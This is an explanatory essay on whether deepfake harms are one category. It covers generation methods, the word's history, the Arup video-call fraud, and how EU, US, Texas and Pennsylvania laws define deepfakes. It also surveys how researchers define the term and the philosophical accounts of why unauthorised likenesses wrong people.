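# Deepfake Harms: One Category or Several?

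## Synthetic media and the question of grouping its harms

Synthetic media is images, video and audio that software has generated or altered. It need not be harmful. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, lists uses such as film post-production and artificial voices for people who have lost their own to diseases like ALS. A deepfake is synthetic media that appears to be an authentic recording, although some laws and authors draw the boundary elsewhere. It usually shows a real person, the subject, doing or saying something they never did or said.

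Newspapers, legislatures and technical bodies use the word "deepfake" for fake nude pictures of schoolgirls, cloned voices used to beg relatives for money, invented speeches by politicians and jokes about the Pope. They often treat these as one problem, to be solved with one law or one technical standard. Despite the shared name, it is not clear that they are one problem, and the answer depends a good deal on what "one problem" means.

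### How software makes synthetic media

A face swap replaces one person's face with another's in existing footage. Early tools relied on two kinds of machine-learning model, variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. A variational autoencoder learns to compress pictures into a compact code and rebuild them from it. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which makes images, together with a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated, and each improves in response to the other. Image generators need no original footage. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture matching a written description remains. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A model takes a sample of the person's voice and produces new speech in it. By 2024 a few seconds of speech could be enough,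 according to Ofcom, which also cites a safety firm's estimate that the cost of a clone had fallen within a year from over $10,000 to a few dollars.

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) point out in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* that a face swap only warps an image of someone, whereas an image generator can store a person's likeness (the features by which others recognise them) and reproduce it in any scene. The training data often already contains enough labelled photographs of celebrities for the model to do this. For anyone else, a user can fine-tune an openly released model, which means training it a little further on pictures of that person. A user can also mask part of a real photograph and have the model fill the gap as instructed, which is called inpainting.

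### Where the word came from

"Deepfakes" was originally the screen name of a user who combined "fake" with "deep learning", the method used to train the face-swapping software. Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, dates the opening of a Reddit forum for deepfake videos to 2 November 2017. Its members used AI to map the faces of actresses, including Gal Gadot, onto existing pornographic clips.

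The etymology site Wordorigins, in its entry *deepfake* (2026), traces the word's later use. The journalist Samantha Cole wrote about the Reddit user for Vice on 11 December 2017, and a hashtag appeared on Twitter two days later. By 24 January 2018 Cole was using "deepfake" as an ordinary noun. On 21 February the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used it on the national-security blog Lawfare for any digital manipulation of sound, images or video that impersonates someone or makes a person appear to have done something. The New York Times explained the term on 5 March.

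In those four months, the range of victims changed, and "deepfake", a word first used for sexual images, became a word for deception. Vice reported that forum members moved on from celebrities to high-school girlfriends and other private people before Reddit closed the forum. Cole had written in the first article that the video seemed believable at a glance but was "not going to fool anyone who looks closely". Sexual images like these can humiliate a woman whether or not anybody believes them. Chesney and Citron, by contrast, described imitation "designed to mislead and deceive".

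Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) that people once saw deepfakes mainly as a problem of nonconsensual pornography, but that the problem now includes video and voice fakes "in any context". Rothman thinks this widening has done damage because urgent calls for legislation have collapsed distinct kinds of fake "into one single monolith", obscuring which existing laws already apply.

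### Four families

The uses that now share the word fall roughly into four families: harassment, fraud, political deception and satire.

Harassment consists mostly of synthetic intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude synthetic media of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent. The fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread across mainstream platforms in early 2024 are a famous example. Harassment also includes faked non-sexual recordings that discredit someone, such as an invented rant in a colleague's voice.

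Political deepfakes are meant to mislead the public. For example, shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, social media users shared a fake audio clip in which the politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Satire is not necessarily harmful. Ofcom gives the example of a picture of Pope Francis in a fashionable white puffer jacket, which an unknown user made with an image generator in 2023. Satire belongs in the discussion because people make it with the same tools, and a rule against deepfakes can cover it.

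The best-known case of deepfake fraud began in mid-January 2024, when a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. The message was about a secret transaction, the South China Morning Post reported. According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside and joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that a police superintendent told reporters everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts.

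The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* (2024), a written reply to a legislator that describes the case without naming the company, states that the police concluded the fraudsters had recorded the conference beforehand, using public video clips and the executive's voice. They did not interact with the employee during it, although retellings tend to suggest a live conversation. They gave their instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment orders by instant message. The police were still investigating in June 2024.

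The fake video was one step in a crime that began with a phishing email and ended in a chat window. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, gave a similar account in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). He called it "technology-enhanced social engineering" and stressed that the criminals had compromised none of the firm's systems. He regarded the crime itself as ancient, but the disguise had become easier. Out of curiosity, Greig tried to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took about 45 minutes and was not very convincing.

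The video must still have helped persuade the employee, who had doubted the message alone. Others have allegedly committed similar fraud on a larger scale. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over an alleged $129 million fraud on companies around the world, in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). ABC News's *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reported the prosecutors' allegation that the accused used AI to impersonate chief executives and attorneys. Police had arrested the three in Spain and the UK, and the extradition requests were pending.

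### Official and scholarly groupings

Ofcom groups deepfakes "according to their core purpose" into those that "demean, defraud and disinform". The grouping depends on what the maker wants, although the verbs suggest effects on people. Makers of demeaning deepfakes mean to humiliate or abuse someone by depicting them falsely. Makers of defrauding deepfakes deceive an individual for material gain, and makers of disinforming ones try to spread distrust or false belief across all or much of a population. A failed scam therefore still counts as defrauding, and a joke that thousands of people mistake for news does not obviously count as disinforming. The scheme has no category for satire, which Ofcom treats as legitimate content, warning that filters on what users may ask a model to make could block it.

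The three groups also differ in how many people must see a fake for it to do harm. A demeaning fake can devastate its subject even if few people, or only the subject, see it. A scam may need only one viewer who believes it, while disinformation needs many viewers.

Ofcom calls its categories "necessarily simplistic", and some deepfakes fit more than one. In sextortion, for instance, a blackmailer threatens to publish a fake sexual image unless the subject pays, so the image is used both to demean and to extract money. Sexual deepfakes of women journalists humiliate the women and may also discourage critical reporting. The categories come from a discussion paper, which does not necessarily represent Ofcom's settled position, though its *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025) restates them.

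Others group these harms differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts scams, fraud, blackmail and nonconsensual intimate imagery under criminal activity, and gives influence and manipulation a separate heading. This merges two of Ofcom's three groups. Rothman instead asks whether the person depicted authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public. An authorised fake that does not deceive is presumed benign, regardless of who made it or why. Bariach and colleagues sort harms into seven categories by type of injury, but caution that one nude image can cause both sexual and reputational harm.

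These schemes don't really compete, because a regulator deciding which duties a platform has, a scientific panel surveying the misuse of AI and a lawyer asking who may sue use categories for different purposes. One grouping is unlikely to suit them all, so the question "are deepfakes one category?" is too vague to answer without a stated purpose.

### Four tests for one category

The claim that the four families form one category could mean any of four things:

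- One definition: a single form of words covers all the families and leaves out what does not belong with them.
- One wrong: whatever makes one family objectionable makes the others objectionable too.
- Common causes: the same developments drive all of them, so that they tend to rise and fall together.
- Common countermeasures: a measure that reduces one of them reduces the rest.

Harms that share a definition can still need different prevention, as poisoning and stabbing show. Both are homicide, the killing of one person by another, and murder by either method wrongs the victim in the same way. Their causes partly overlap. Jealousy and greed lie behind both, but a poisoner needs planning and access to a toxin, while a stabbing may need only a quarrel with a knife at hand. Prevention is largely separate. Restricting the sale of toxic chemicals does not prevent stabbings, and searching people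 for knives at a nightclub door will not find a poisoner. A legislature can sensibly write one law of murder for both. A city would be wrong to plan its prevention around poison alone on the ground that both are homicide, though the definition of homicide would not be at fault.

A single safeguard can also prevent different kinds of harm. A locked front door keeps burglars out and small children off the road, but burglary and a toddler's wandering are not the same wrong.

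For deepfakes, each test matters to a different decision. Without a workable definition, a statute will cover the wrong cases and researchers counting deepfakes will count different things. Whether the harms share a common wrong affects who has a complaint and what the offence should be. It helps here to distinguish subject-centred harm, which falls on the person depicted and can occur even if no viewer is fooled, from viewer-centred harm, which works by making viewers believe something false or distrust something true. A fake nude can cause the first kind without the second. The Arup fraud depended on deceiving viewers, though the executive whose face and voice the criminals imitated may also have had a grievance.

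Causes matter for prediction. If cheap tools alone explain the growth of every type of deepfake harm, a rise in voice-clone scams is a warning that fake sexual images will increase too. The scams may not be a warning if motives and ways of distribution matter more. Countermeasures matter for deciding where to direct money and effort, and a success against one type of harm can look like progress against all of them. The Hong Kong government passes on police advice to confirm by telephone any request for money made in a video or audio recording. A call to the real finance chief could well have stopped the Arup transfers, but a call would not help a student whose classmates are sharing a nude picture that they all know is fake.

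## How laws and researchers define a deepfake

A definition of "deepfake" can draw on seven elements:

- Technology: whether AI, or at least a computer, must have produced the material.
- Realism: how closely the material must resemble a genuine recording.
- Subject matter: whether a real person must appear, or whether invented people, places and events count too.
- Falsity: whether the material must show something that did not happen.
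- Intent: whether the maker must have meant to deceive.
- Consent: whether permission from the person depicted takes the material outside the definition.
- Sexual content: whether the material must show nudity or sexual activity.

Lawmakers seldom use all seven elements, and their choice can change what counts as a deepfake. Without a consent element, a digital double that an actor has licensed to a film studio counts as one. If the definition requires a real person to appear, a photorealistic picture of a bombing that never happened does not count.

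### The European Union's broad definition

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in 2024. Article 3(60) defines a "deep fake" as a picture, sound recording or video that someone has generated or manipulated with AI. It must resemble "existing" people, things, places or events, and it must "falsely appear" to somebody to be genuine or true. The definition does not depend on consent, sexual content or the maker's motives.

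The definition supports a labelling duty. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who makes a deep fake with AI for professional purposes has had to disclose that it is artificial. About two weeks earlier, the European Commission explained how it reads the law in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

Before the European Commission published its guidelines, the law firm Schjødt pointed out in *Deep fakes in the AI Act* that the word "existing" seems to require a real counterpart. The Commission (2026) takes the opposite view. It is enough if the person or thing "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because invented subjects can deceive people too. Pictures of dragons, or of elephants driving cars, remain outside the definition. On this reading, "existing" seems to exclude little, since almost any photorealistic picture of ordinary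 life resembles something that could exist. The guidelines are advice on applying the Act and not part of it, so a court could still read the word more literally.

The words "falsely appear" do not refer to anyone's intentions either, so a company that innocently posts a misleading clip has still made a deep fake. The Commission tells companies to consider the whole audience they can foresee, including children and elderly people, instead of an average viewer. A clip that would fool only part of that audience can qualify. But a company does not have to consider what might happen if strangers spread a clip from its staff newsletter.

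Whether content counts as a deep fake also depends on its setting. Filmgoers do not expect scenery to be real, so an AI backdrop behind live actors is not a deep fake, but a digitally rejuvenated actor or a replica of a dead actor is. The Commission's other examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees and an advertising picture that makes a product look better than it is. Mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement are not deep fakes. Reed Smith, another law firm, reports in *Always read the label* that some in the tech industry had hoped for a narrower concept than the one in earlier drafts, but did not get it.

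Labelling rules elsewhere also start from broad categories. China's rules on "AI-generated synthetic content", in force since September 2025, cover text, pictures, sound and virtual scenes, whether or not anyone could mistake them for recordings. India's rules, as amended in February 2026, are closer to the European model. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio and visual material that appears real and portrays a person or event, and exempt routine editing.

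### Definitions that require a real person

American lawmakers have mostly started their definitions from the person imitated. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019) added "deep fake video" to section 255.004 of the state's Election Code, defining it as a video "created with the intent to deceive" in which a real person seems to be "performing an action that did not occur in reality". The law makes it a crime to create such a video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. Because the definition covers only video, it would exclude a sound clip like the one of Michal Šimečka that spread before Slovakia's election.

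The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) includes sound. Its term is "forged digital likeness", which means a computer-generated visual representation of an actual, identifiable person, or an audio recording of such a person's voice, that meets four conditions:

1. Someone has created or modified it to closely resemble a genuine picture or recording of the person.
2. It "materially misrepresents the appearance, speech or behavior of the individual", changing their fundamental character.
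3. It is "likely to deceive a reasonable person" into thinking it genuine.
4. The person did not consent to its creation and distribution.

A likeness must meet all four conditions to count as forged, which excludes convincing fakes that the subject approved and unauthorised fakes that nobody would believe. To commit the crime of digital forgery, a person must also distribute the likeness as genuine and intend to defraud or injure someone, or to help somebody else do so. Taking reasonable steps to warn viewers is a defence. The offence is a misdemeanour, or a felony when the fake is part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Digital Forgery Law Targets AI Scams and Financial Exploitation* (2025) gives the example of faking a grandchild's voice to get money from an older relative.

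The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, leaves deception out of its definition. It would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness, with control over what it calls a "digital replica". The text introduced in May 2026, which a committee amended in June, describes this as a new, "computer-generated" and very realistic representation that people can easily recognise as the voice or likeness of a particular person, living or dead. Either the person must not have performed in the recording, or the replica must materially alter the "fundamental character" of a performance they did give. Authorised remixing and remastering do not count.

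A prominent notice that a video is fake could take it outside Pennsylvania's definition of a forged likeness, but it would not affect whether the video is a digital replica under the federal bill. Lack of consent is also part of Pennsylvania's definition, whereas under the federal bill an authorised replica is still a replica, and permission only removes liability for publishing it.

### Definitions of intimate images

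The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) uses the word "Deepfakes" in its full title but not in its operative text, which defines a "digital forgery" as an "intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual" made with software, machine learning, AI "or any other computer-generated or technological means". The person may be identifiable by something other than a face, such as a birthmark. The depiction must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole".

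This last condition, that the image could pass as genuine, fits oddly with the Act's main concern, which is subject-centred harm. That harm does not depend on anyone believing the image, so a crude fake could humiliate its subject and still be excluded. The 19th (2025), an American news organisation, reports that advocates thought a viral fake video of Donald Trump licking Elon Musk's feet would not necessarily qualify. That video might fall outside the definition simply because feet are not intimate parts, but the realism condition would matter even for an explicit image.

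Congress wrote separate offences for forgeries and authentic images. For authentic images of adults, the publisher must have known, or had reason to know, that the person shown reasonably expected privacy. For forgeries of adults, the requirement is instead that the person shown did not consent to publication. In both cases, the person must not have voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, the image must not be a matter of public concern, and publication must be intended to cause harm or actually cause it. The maximum sentence for publishing either kind of image is two years. For threatening to publish, it is two years for an authentic image and 18 months for a forgery.

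In England, by contrast, the same offence in the Sexual Offences Act 2003 covers sharing intimate photographs or films and sharing computer-made images that appear to be photographs. The offence uses no special term for the computer-made images.

The European Union did not use its existing definition of "deep fake" when it legislated on sexual images. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The prohibition took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). If the ban had used the older definition, the supplier of a "nudifying" app could have argued that its pictures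 did not "falsely appear" authentic, as that definition requires, because users knew they were fake.

The new rule still requires realism, but only of the face, voice or body, which must be credible "regardless of the realism of the context", according to the regulation's preamble. An image of a convincing nude body on Mars would therefore qualify in Europe. It might not qualify under the American Act, because a reasonable person looking at the whole picture would see that it was fake. Both laws probably exclude cartoons.

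The European text also lists the intimate parts it covers, which makes its scope clear but excludes some victims. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* cites Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, on AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women may experience these as a serious violation of privacy, although the images show none of the listed parts.

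### Eight cases

The differences are easiest to see when the same cases go through all six definitions. Some facts need fixing first:

- The classmate is an adult student, and someone has written "fake" across a photorealistic AI image of her.
- The phone scammer plays a recording of a cloned voice.
- The parody is a realistic AI video of a politician advertising something absurd.
- An ordinary editing program has slowed a genuine speech until the speaker sounds drunk.
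- The explosion is an AI picture of a city street with nobody in it.
- The actor has licensed the replica for a film with no sexual scenes.
- The genuine intimate image is an unaltered photograph.
- The romance scammer uses non-sexual AI pictures of a person who does not exist.

Each cell shows whether the material fits the definition and which element decides this. Breaking the law usually requires more than fitting the definition.

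| Case | EU "deep fake" | TAKE IT DOWN "digital forgery" | Texas "deep fake video" | Pennsylvania "forged digital likeness" | NO FAKES "digital replica" | EU ban on intimate material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a classmate, marked "fake" | Probably: a label does not undo false appearance | Unclear: realism "as a whole" | No: not a video | No: unlikely to deceive | Yes: realistic likeness | Yes: realistic, sexual, no consent |
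| Cloned-voice call to a grandparent | Yes: false appearance, and audio counts | No: not sexual | No: not a video | Yes: deceptive, no consent | Yes: realistic voice | No: not sexual |
| Unlabelled parody advert | Probably: intent is irrelevant | No: not sexual | No: no intent to deceive | Depends: would a reasonable person believe it? | Yes: realistic likeness | No: not sexual |
| Genuine footage slowed down | No: no AI | No: not sexual | Arguable: did the "action" occur? | Arguable: is it "computer-generated"? | Arguable: is it "computer-generated"? | No: not sexual |
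| Synthetic explosion, nobody in it | Yes: events count | No: no person | No: no person | No: no person | No: no person | No: no person |
| Authorised replica of an actor | Yes: consent is irrelevant | No: not sexual | No: no intent to deceive | No: the actor consented | Yes: consent affects only liability | No: not sexual |
| Genuine intimate image, shared without consent | No: no AI | No: authentic | No: nothing false | No: nothing false | No: the person did appear | No: no AI |
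| Invented person in a romance scam | Yes: could plausibly exist | No: no real person | No: no real person | No: no real person | No: no real person | No: no real person |

No two columns are the same, and no case gets a yes in every column. Deepfakes are named for their technology, but that element determines only five of the 48 results.

The marked image of the classmate is the hardest case. It appears to meet the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, which covers content that falsely appears authentic, even though it carries the word "fake". The Act requires deep fakes to be labelled, and if a label took content outside the definition, that duty would vanish as soon as anyone complied with it. The Commission also uses the phrase "labelled deep fake image" in its guidelines when it explains that labelling does not make illegal content legal.

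Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a defendant could argue that the word is part of the picture and so makes the whole picture easy to tell from an authentic one. A prosecutor could reply that the body underneath still looks real. The defendant's argument would be weaker if the word appeared only in a caption. The word's position, or even its presence, may make very little difference to the student.

Several of the examples that meet a law's definition would not lead to a penalty. The voice in the grandparent's call is a digital replica, but the NO FAKES bill would make people liable only for making an unauthorised replica available to the public or for distributing products or services designed to produce such replicas. A scammer who phones one person does neither. The bill also exempts satire. A student who made the picture of a classmate at home would not have to label it under the AI Act, which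 binds only professional users. The result under Pennsylvania's law depends on whether the scammer used a recording. If software generated the cloned voice live, a defence lawyer could argue that there was no "audio recording".

Slowed footage is also difficult to classify because the politician did give the speech, though at a different speed. Whether the footage shows an "action that did not occur" under the Texas law depends on whether the action is described as giving the speech or slurring it. The other two doubtful results depend on whether slowing a film makes it "computer-generated".

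None of the definitions covers a genuine intimate photograph, nor should a definition of a fake. But a woman whose former partner shares a real nude picture of her has much in common with one whose former partner shares a fake. A law limited to deepfakes separates their cases and groups the second with a synthetic depiction of an explosion. Most of the definitions also separate similar frauds. Someone who loses their savings to a scammer posing as a lover with an AI-generated face is no better off than someone who loses them to a scammer using a clone of a grandchild's voice. Only the AI Act's definition covers both, and only because the Commission reads "existing" broadly.

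### What researchers mean by it

Academic usage is narrower than European law in some ways and looser in others. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, searched Google Scholar for "deepfake" together with "artificial intelligence" and found 17,200 results from November 2017 to May 2025. They took the 1,000 that Google ranked most relevant and removed duplicates, retracted papers, work without peer review and older papers that nobody had cited. Of the remaining 826 papers, 659 defined the term explicitly or implicitly, and 167 did not define it.

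The team then classified the definitions along three dimensions, developed with help from GPT-5 and subject experts. The first is the source of the identity, which may involve transferring one person's identity onto another, modifying a person while keeping their identity, or synthesising somebody who does not exist. The second is whether the purpose is deceptive. The third is whether the change is holistic, affecting the whole identity or scene, or targeted at particular features. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, extracted each definition, assigned the categories and gave its reasons. In 120 papers, the category it assigned did not match its reasons, and the researchers resolved these cases by hand.

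Three sources, two kinds of intent and two extents of change allow 12 combinations. The paper lists eight:

| Source of identity | Intent | Extent of change | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Deceptive | Holistic | 470 |
| Transfer | Deceptive | Targeted | 145 |
| Transfer | Non-deceptive | Holistic | 28 |
| Modification | Deceptive | Targeted | 42 |
| Modification | Non-deceptive | Holistic | 8 |
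| Modification | Non-deceptive | Targeted | 6 |
| Complete synthesis | Deceptive | Holistic | 31 |
| Complete synthesis | Non-deceptive | Holistic | 8 |

A paper can appear in more than one row, so the counts add up to more than 659. Identity transfer was described in 628 papers (95.3%) and deceptive uses in 624 (94.7%), while only 39 (5.9%) included wholly invented people. Most of these researchers still see a deepfake roughly as it was on Reddit in 2017, with one person's face on another's body, except that its purpose is now to deceive. Views have broadened a little. None of the 23 papers from 2018 and 2019 dealt only with non-deceptive uses, compared with 6.3% of the 460 papers from 2022 to 2024.

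The numbers are rough. The four non-deceptive rows add up to 50, but 110 papers discussed non-deceptive uses, so at least 60 are missing from these rows. Some of the classifications also look wrong. The appendix files two papers under identity transfer, although it describes one paper's deepfakes as generated text comments and the other's as AI-generated face images. Mistakes like these would inflate the largest category, though it would take a great many to overturn a figure of 95%. The search terms matter more, because someone who studies fake nudes as "image-based sexual abuse", or cloned voices as "spoofing", might never write "deepfake", and their work would then be missing from the sample.

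For the question of grouping, the study's most important feature is that its dimensions include neither consent nor sexual content. The category of 470 papers therefore contains work on nonconsensual intimate images, political misinformation and identity theft. Liu and colleagues found considerable variety in how researchers describe the making of deepfakes, but their scheme could not have shown whether researchers distinguish humiliating the person depicted from deceiving the viewer. The scheme also counts intimate images as deceptive more or less by default, although the original Reddit videos did not need to deceive anyone.

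### Defining by technology or by result

Based on their findings, Liu and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could focus on deceptive intent and actual harm, as fraud and defamation law does, instead of on the technology. They overstate part of their criticism of existing law. They say current frameworks mainly favour wholesale prohibition, and they cite the AI Act as an example of treating deepfakes as a single category. The Act did have a single category when they wrote, but it required disclosure and did not ban deepfakes as such.

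The argument for ignoring the technology is still good. A definition tied to AI misses a fake nude made by hand in an image editor, though the person depicted suffers just as much. It also invites pointless disputes about which tool a defendant used and goes out of date as tools change. Texas legislators seem to have recognized some of these problems. An earlier version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* covered only a video "created with artificial intelligence". The enacted version dropped those words, which would have excluded slowed footage.

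The usual objection to broad definitions is that they cover ordinary editing. Meding and Sorge raise it against the AI Act in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024). Their examples include phones that use AI to improve pictures of the moon, and software that swaps a face in a group photograph. These pictures show something the camera did not capture at that moment, but most people would hesitate to call them deepfakes.

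The Commission answers part of the objection in its later guidelines. Colour correction, noise reduction, cosmetic adjustments and the removal of a passer-by will usually be too minor to create a deep fake. That removal might still matter in a news photograph, where viewers rely on the background being accurate. Giving a friend a better expression in a group photograph is harder to classify. It sounds like a cosmetic adjustment, but in a related part of the guidelines, on marking AI output, the Commission lists "face replacement" among changes that alter meaning. The guidelines leave most such questions to case-by-case judgment, which is flexible but gives camera designers little certainty.

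American critics have a similar worry about the NO FAKES bill. In *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects that the definition of "digital replica" is broad and that games depend on such replicas. Games contain digital versions of actors like Keanu Reeves and of professional American footballers, and developers use the same techniques for background characters. A studio with a licence would not be liable for using an actor's likeness, but the definition would still cover its ordinary work, and the studio would need to make sure every licence was valid.

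These objections are sound, but they do not show that technology-neutral drafting is the cause. Tying a definition to a particular harm narrows it much more than listing tools does. The AI Act's definition requires AI, yet it is the broadest of the six. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition covers images made by almost any technical means, but it is among the narrowest because it is limited to intimate images of identifiable people.

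Two Texas bills from 2025 show what can happen when such elements change. One (Texas Legislature, 2025) proposed deleting "intent to deceive" from the definition of a deep fake video. The drafters then had to add explicit exceptions for material that the intent element had excluded, including satire that a reasonable viewer would recognise and images with only superficial changes to qualities such as brightness or colour.

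The other bill, also in the Texas Legislature, kept the requirement of intent to deceive but covered "artificially generated media" instead of video. This would include written text made or modified with generative AI "or other computer software", even if no real person appeared in it. Read literally, the definition would cover a misleading campaign leaflet typed in a word processor, so the bill would have come close to banning lies in elections.

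A technology element has one practical advantage. The maker of a video knows whether AI produced it, but may not know whether it will mislead or hurt anyone. That makes technology a reasonable trigger for a duty that applies before publication, such as labelling, where covering a harmless clip does little damage, but a poor trigger for a prison sentence. Liu and colleagues suggest minimal restrictions on wholly invented people, which would be sensible for a synthetic actor in a film. But a rule based on the source of the identity would then not cover a romance scammer's invented lover, so the law would need a separate rule against deceptive use.

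A single definition can therefore cover all four families of deepfake. The AI Act's definition does, but it also covers licensed actors and flattering pictures of products. Legislatures could exclude these by adding requirements, but each of the obvious requirements would also exclude some deepfakes in the four families. Requiring the material to be sexual would exclude scams, requiring intent to deceive would exclude the classmate's picture, and requiring a real person to appear would exclude both the explosion and the invented lover.

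## What makes a deepfake wrong

Hardly anyone objects to a film studio's licensed replica of an actor, although it is a deep fake under the AI Act. So a deepfake isn't wrong simply because it is a deepfake. The four families share a wrong only if the same further feature makes a fake nude, a scam call and an invented political speech objectionable.

The best candidate is the use of someone's likeness without their permission. An argument that this is the single wrong behind all bad deepfakes could run as follows:

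1. People have a moral claim over how others use their face and voice, because these are so much a part of who someone is.
2. Anyone who makes a person appear to do something they never did, without their permission, violates that claim.
3. The violation wrongs the person even if it does them no harm and fools nobody.
4. Every objectionable deepfake involves such a violation, and the violation is the main thing wrong with it.

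Philosophers have mostly tried to show that people have a claim over their likeness and that violating it can be wrong without doing harm. Even if both points are true, some objectionable deepfakes might not violate that claim.

### Willingness and permission

In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, the philosopher de Ruiter (2021) considers deepfakes morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The most distinctive wrong is to use a person's image or voice to portray them "in ways in which they would be unwilling to be portrayed". De Ruiter thinks protection against such manipulation should be a fundamental moral right because image and voice are so closely tied to identity.

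Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, starts from authority instead of willingness, arguing that a deepfake is wrong in part when it overrides the subject's authority over who may do what with their likeness. That authority rests on an interest in "authorship", which means being the only source of the actions and performances that others attribute to you. A deepfake makes a person appear to say or do things they never willed, which Kirkpatrick calls "algorithmic conscription".

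The two accounts usually agree, but not always. Suppose a fan fakes a video in which a singer asks for donations to a charity, and the singer, who supports the charity, is delighted. She does not object to appearing that way, so the video lacks the wrong de Ruiter considers most distinctive of deepfakes. On Kirkpatrick's account, the fan has still wronged her by not asking permission, because even people who care little about their public image have an interest in being the sole authors of what they do. On the same account, someone who agrees to a deepfake has no complaint against its maker, even if it damages them.

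Neither philosopher claims that unauthorised use is the only thing that can make a deepfake wrong. De Ruiter gives separate weight to deception and intent, and Kirkpatrick qualifies the thesis with "in part". The authority account is still the natural one to test because it requires neither harm nor deception, so it should cover more cases than its rivals.

### A fake that nobody will ever see

A simpler explanation is that deepfakes are wrong when they harm someone. This explains many cases. A fake nude can make its subject lose a job or harm their mental health. An invented speech can mislead voters, and a steady supply of fakes can make people doubt genuine recordings. The harm account also explains why a lecturer does nothing wrong by showing students a clearly marked deepfake to teach them about manipulation. Anyone who later cuts off the warning and spreads the clip is to blame.

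Kirkpatrick thinks harm cannot be the whole explanation, because of a case that the philosopher Carl Öhman published in 2020. B makes a pornographic deepfake of A from pictures of herself that she has put on the internet. The technology guarantees that B can never share the film and that nobody else, including A, can ever learn that it exists. Öhman claims that most people would still feel that B is doing something wrong. If that feeling is right, the wrong cannot consist in humiliation, blackmail or a lost job, since the case excludes all of them.

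One reply is that B will come to see A as a sexual object, which harms A. Kirkpatrick responds by changing the case so that a program picks A at random from a stock of public photographs and B never learns whom the film shows. Making the film may still objectify A, but it doesn't harm her in the ordinary sense, because it makes no difference to how her life goes.

Wrongs without harm are familiar outside this debate, and philosophers call them "bare wrongings". A trespasser wrongs you by walking through your house while you are out, even if he leaves everything as it was. So does someone who secretly photographs you after promising not to. Kirkpatrick borrows an explanation from the philosopher David Owens, on which we have interests in things like health and money, but also an interest, which matters to us for its own sake, in deciding what other people may do to us and with what is ours.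 B overrides A's say over what others may make her appear to do, just as the trespasser overrides the owner's say over who comes in.

Öhman's case supports all this only weakly. Kirkpatrick admits that intuitions about private deepfakes are less firm than intuitions about other harmless wrongs, and concedes a "stalemate" with readers who see these deepfakes as just sexual fantasies aided by better technology. The philosophers Story and Jenkins concluded in a 2023 paper that making pornographic deepfakes is not obviously wrong in itself if they are kept strictly private.

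The story's guarantee is also hard to believe, because no real file is certain never to leak. Readers who have heard of many leaks may keep reacting to the risk even after being told there is none, and then harm would explain their unease after all. The trespass case is better because readers can easily believe that the intruder touched nothing, and people object anyway. It shows that bare wrongings exist. Whether a private deepfake is one of them depends on whether a claim over one's likeness is enough like ownership of a house.

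### Accurate fakes and a forged cheque

Story and Jenkins, whose account Kirkpatrick describes and criticises, argue that sharing pornographic deepfakes is wrong because people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity. People have this right because they need some control over how they relate to others. Deliberately distributing a false representation of someone without their consent violates it. That is a pro tanto wrong, meaning one that other considerations could outweigh. The account does not apply to Öhman's case, since a film that nobody sees cannot alter anybody's social identity.

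In Kirkpatrick's second case, "Pornstar's Deepfake", people do see the deepfake. A pornographic actor has performed a scene that is publicly available with the actor's consent. Someone hires a body double to re-enact it frame by frame, puts the actor's face on the double, and distributes the result. Viewers could not tell it from the original. They form no false beliefs about the actor's work and learn nothing that was private. Kirkpatrick judges that the faker has still wronged the actor, and that Story and Jenkins cannot explain why.

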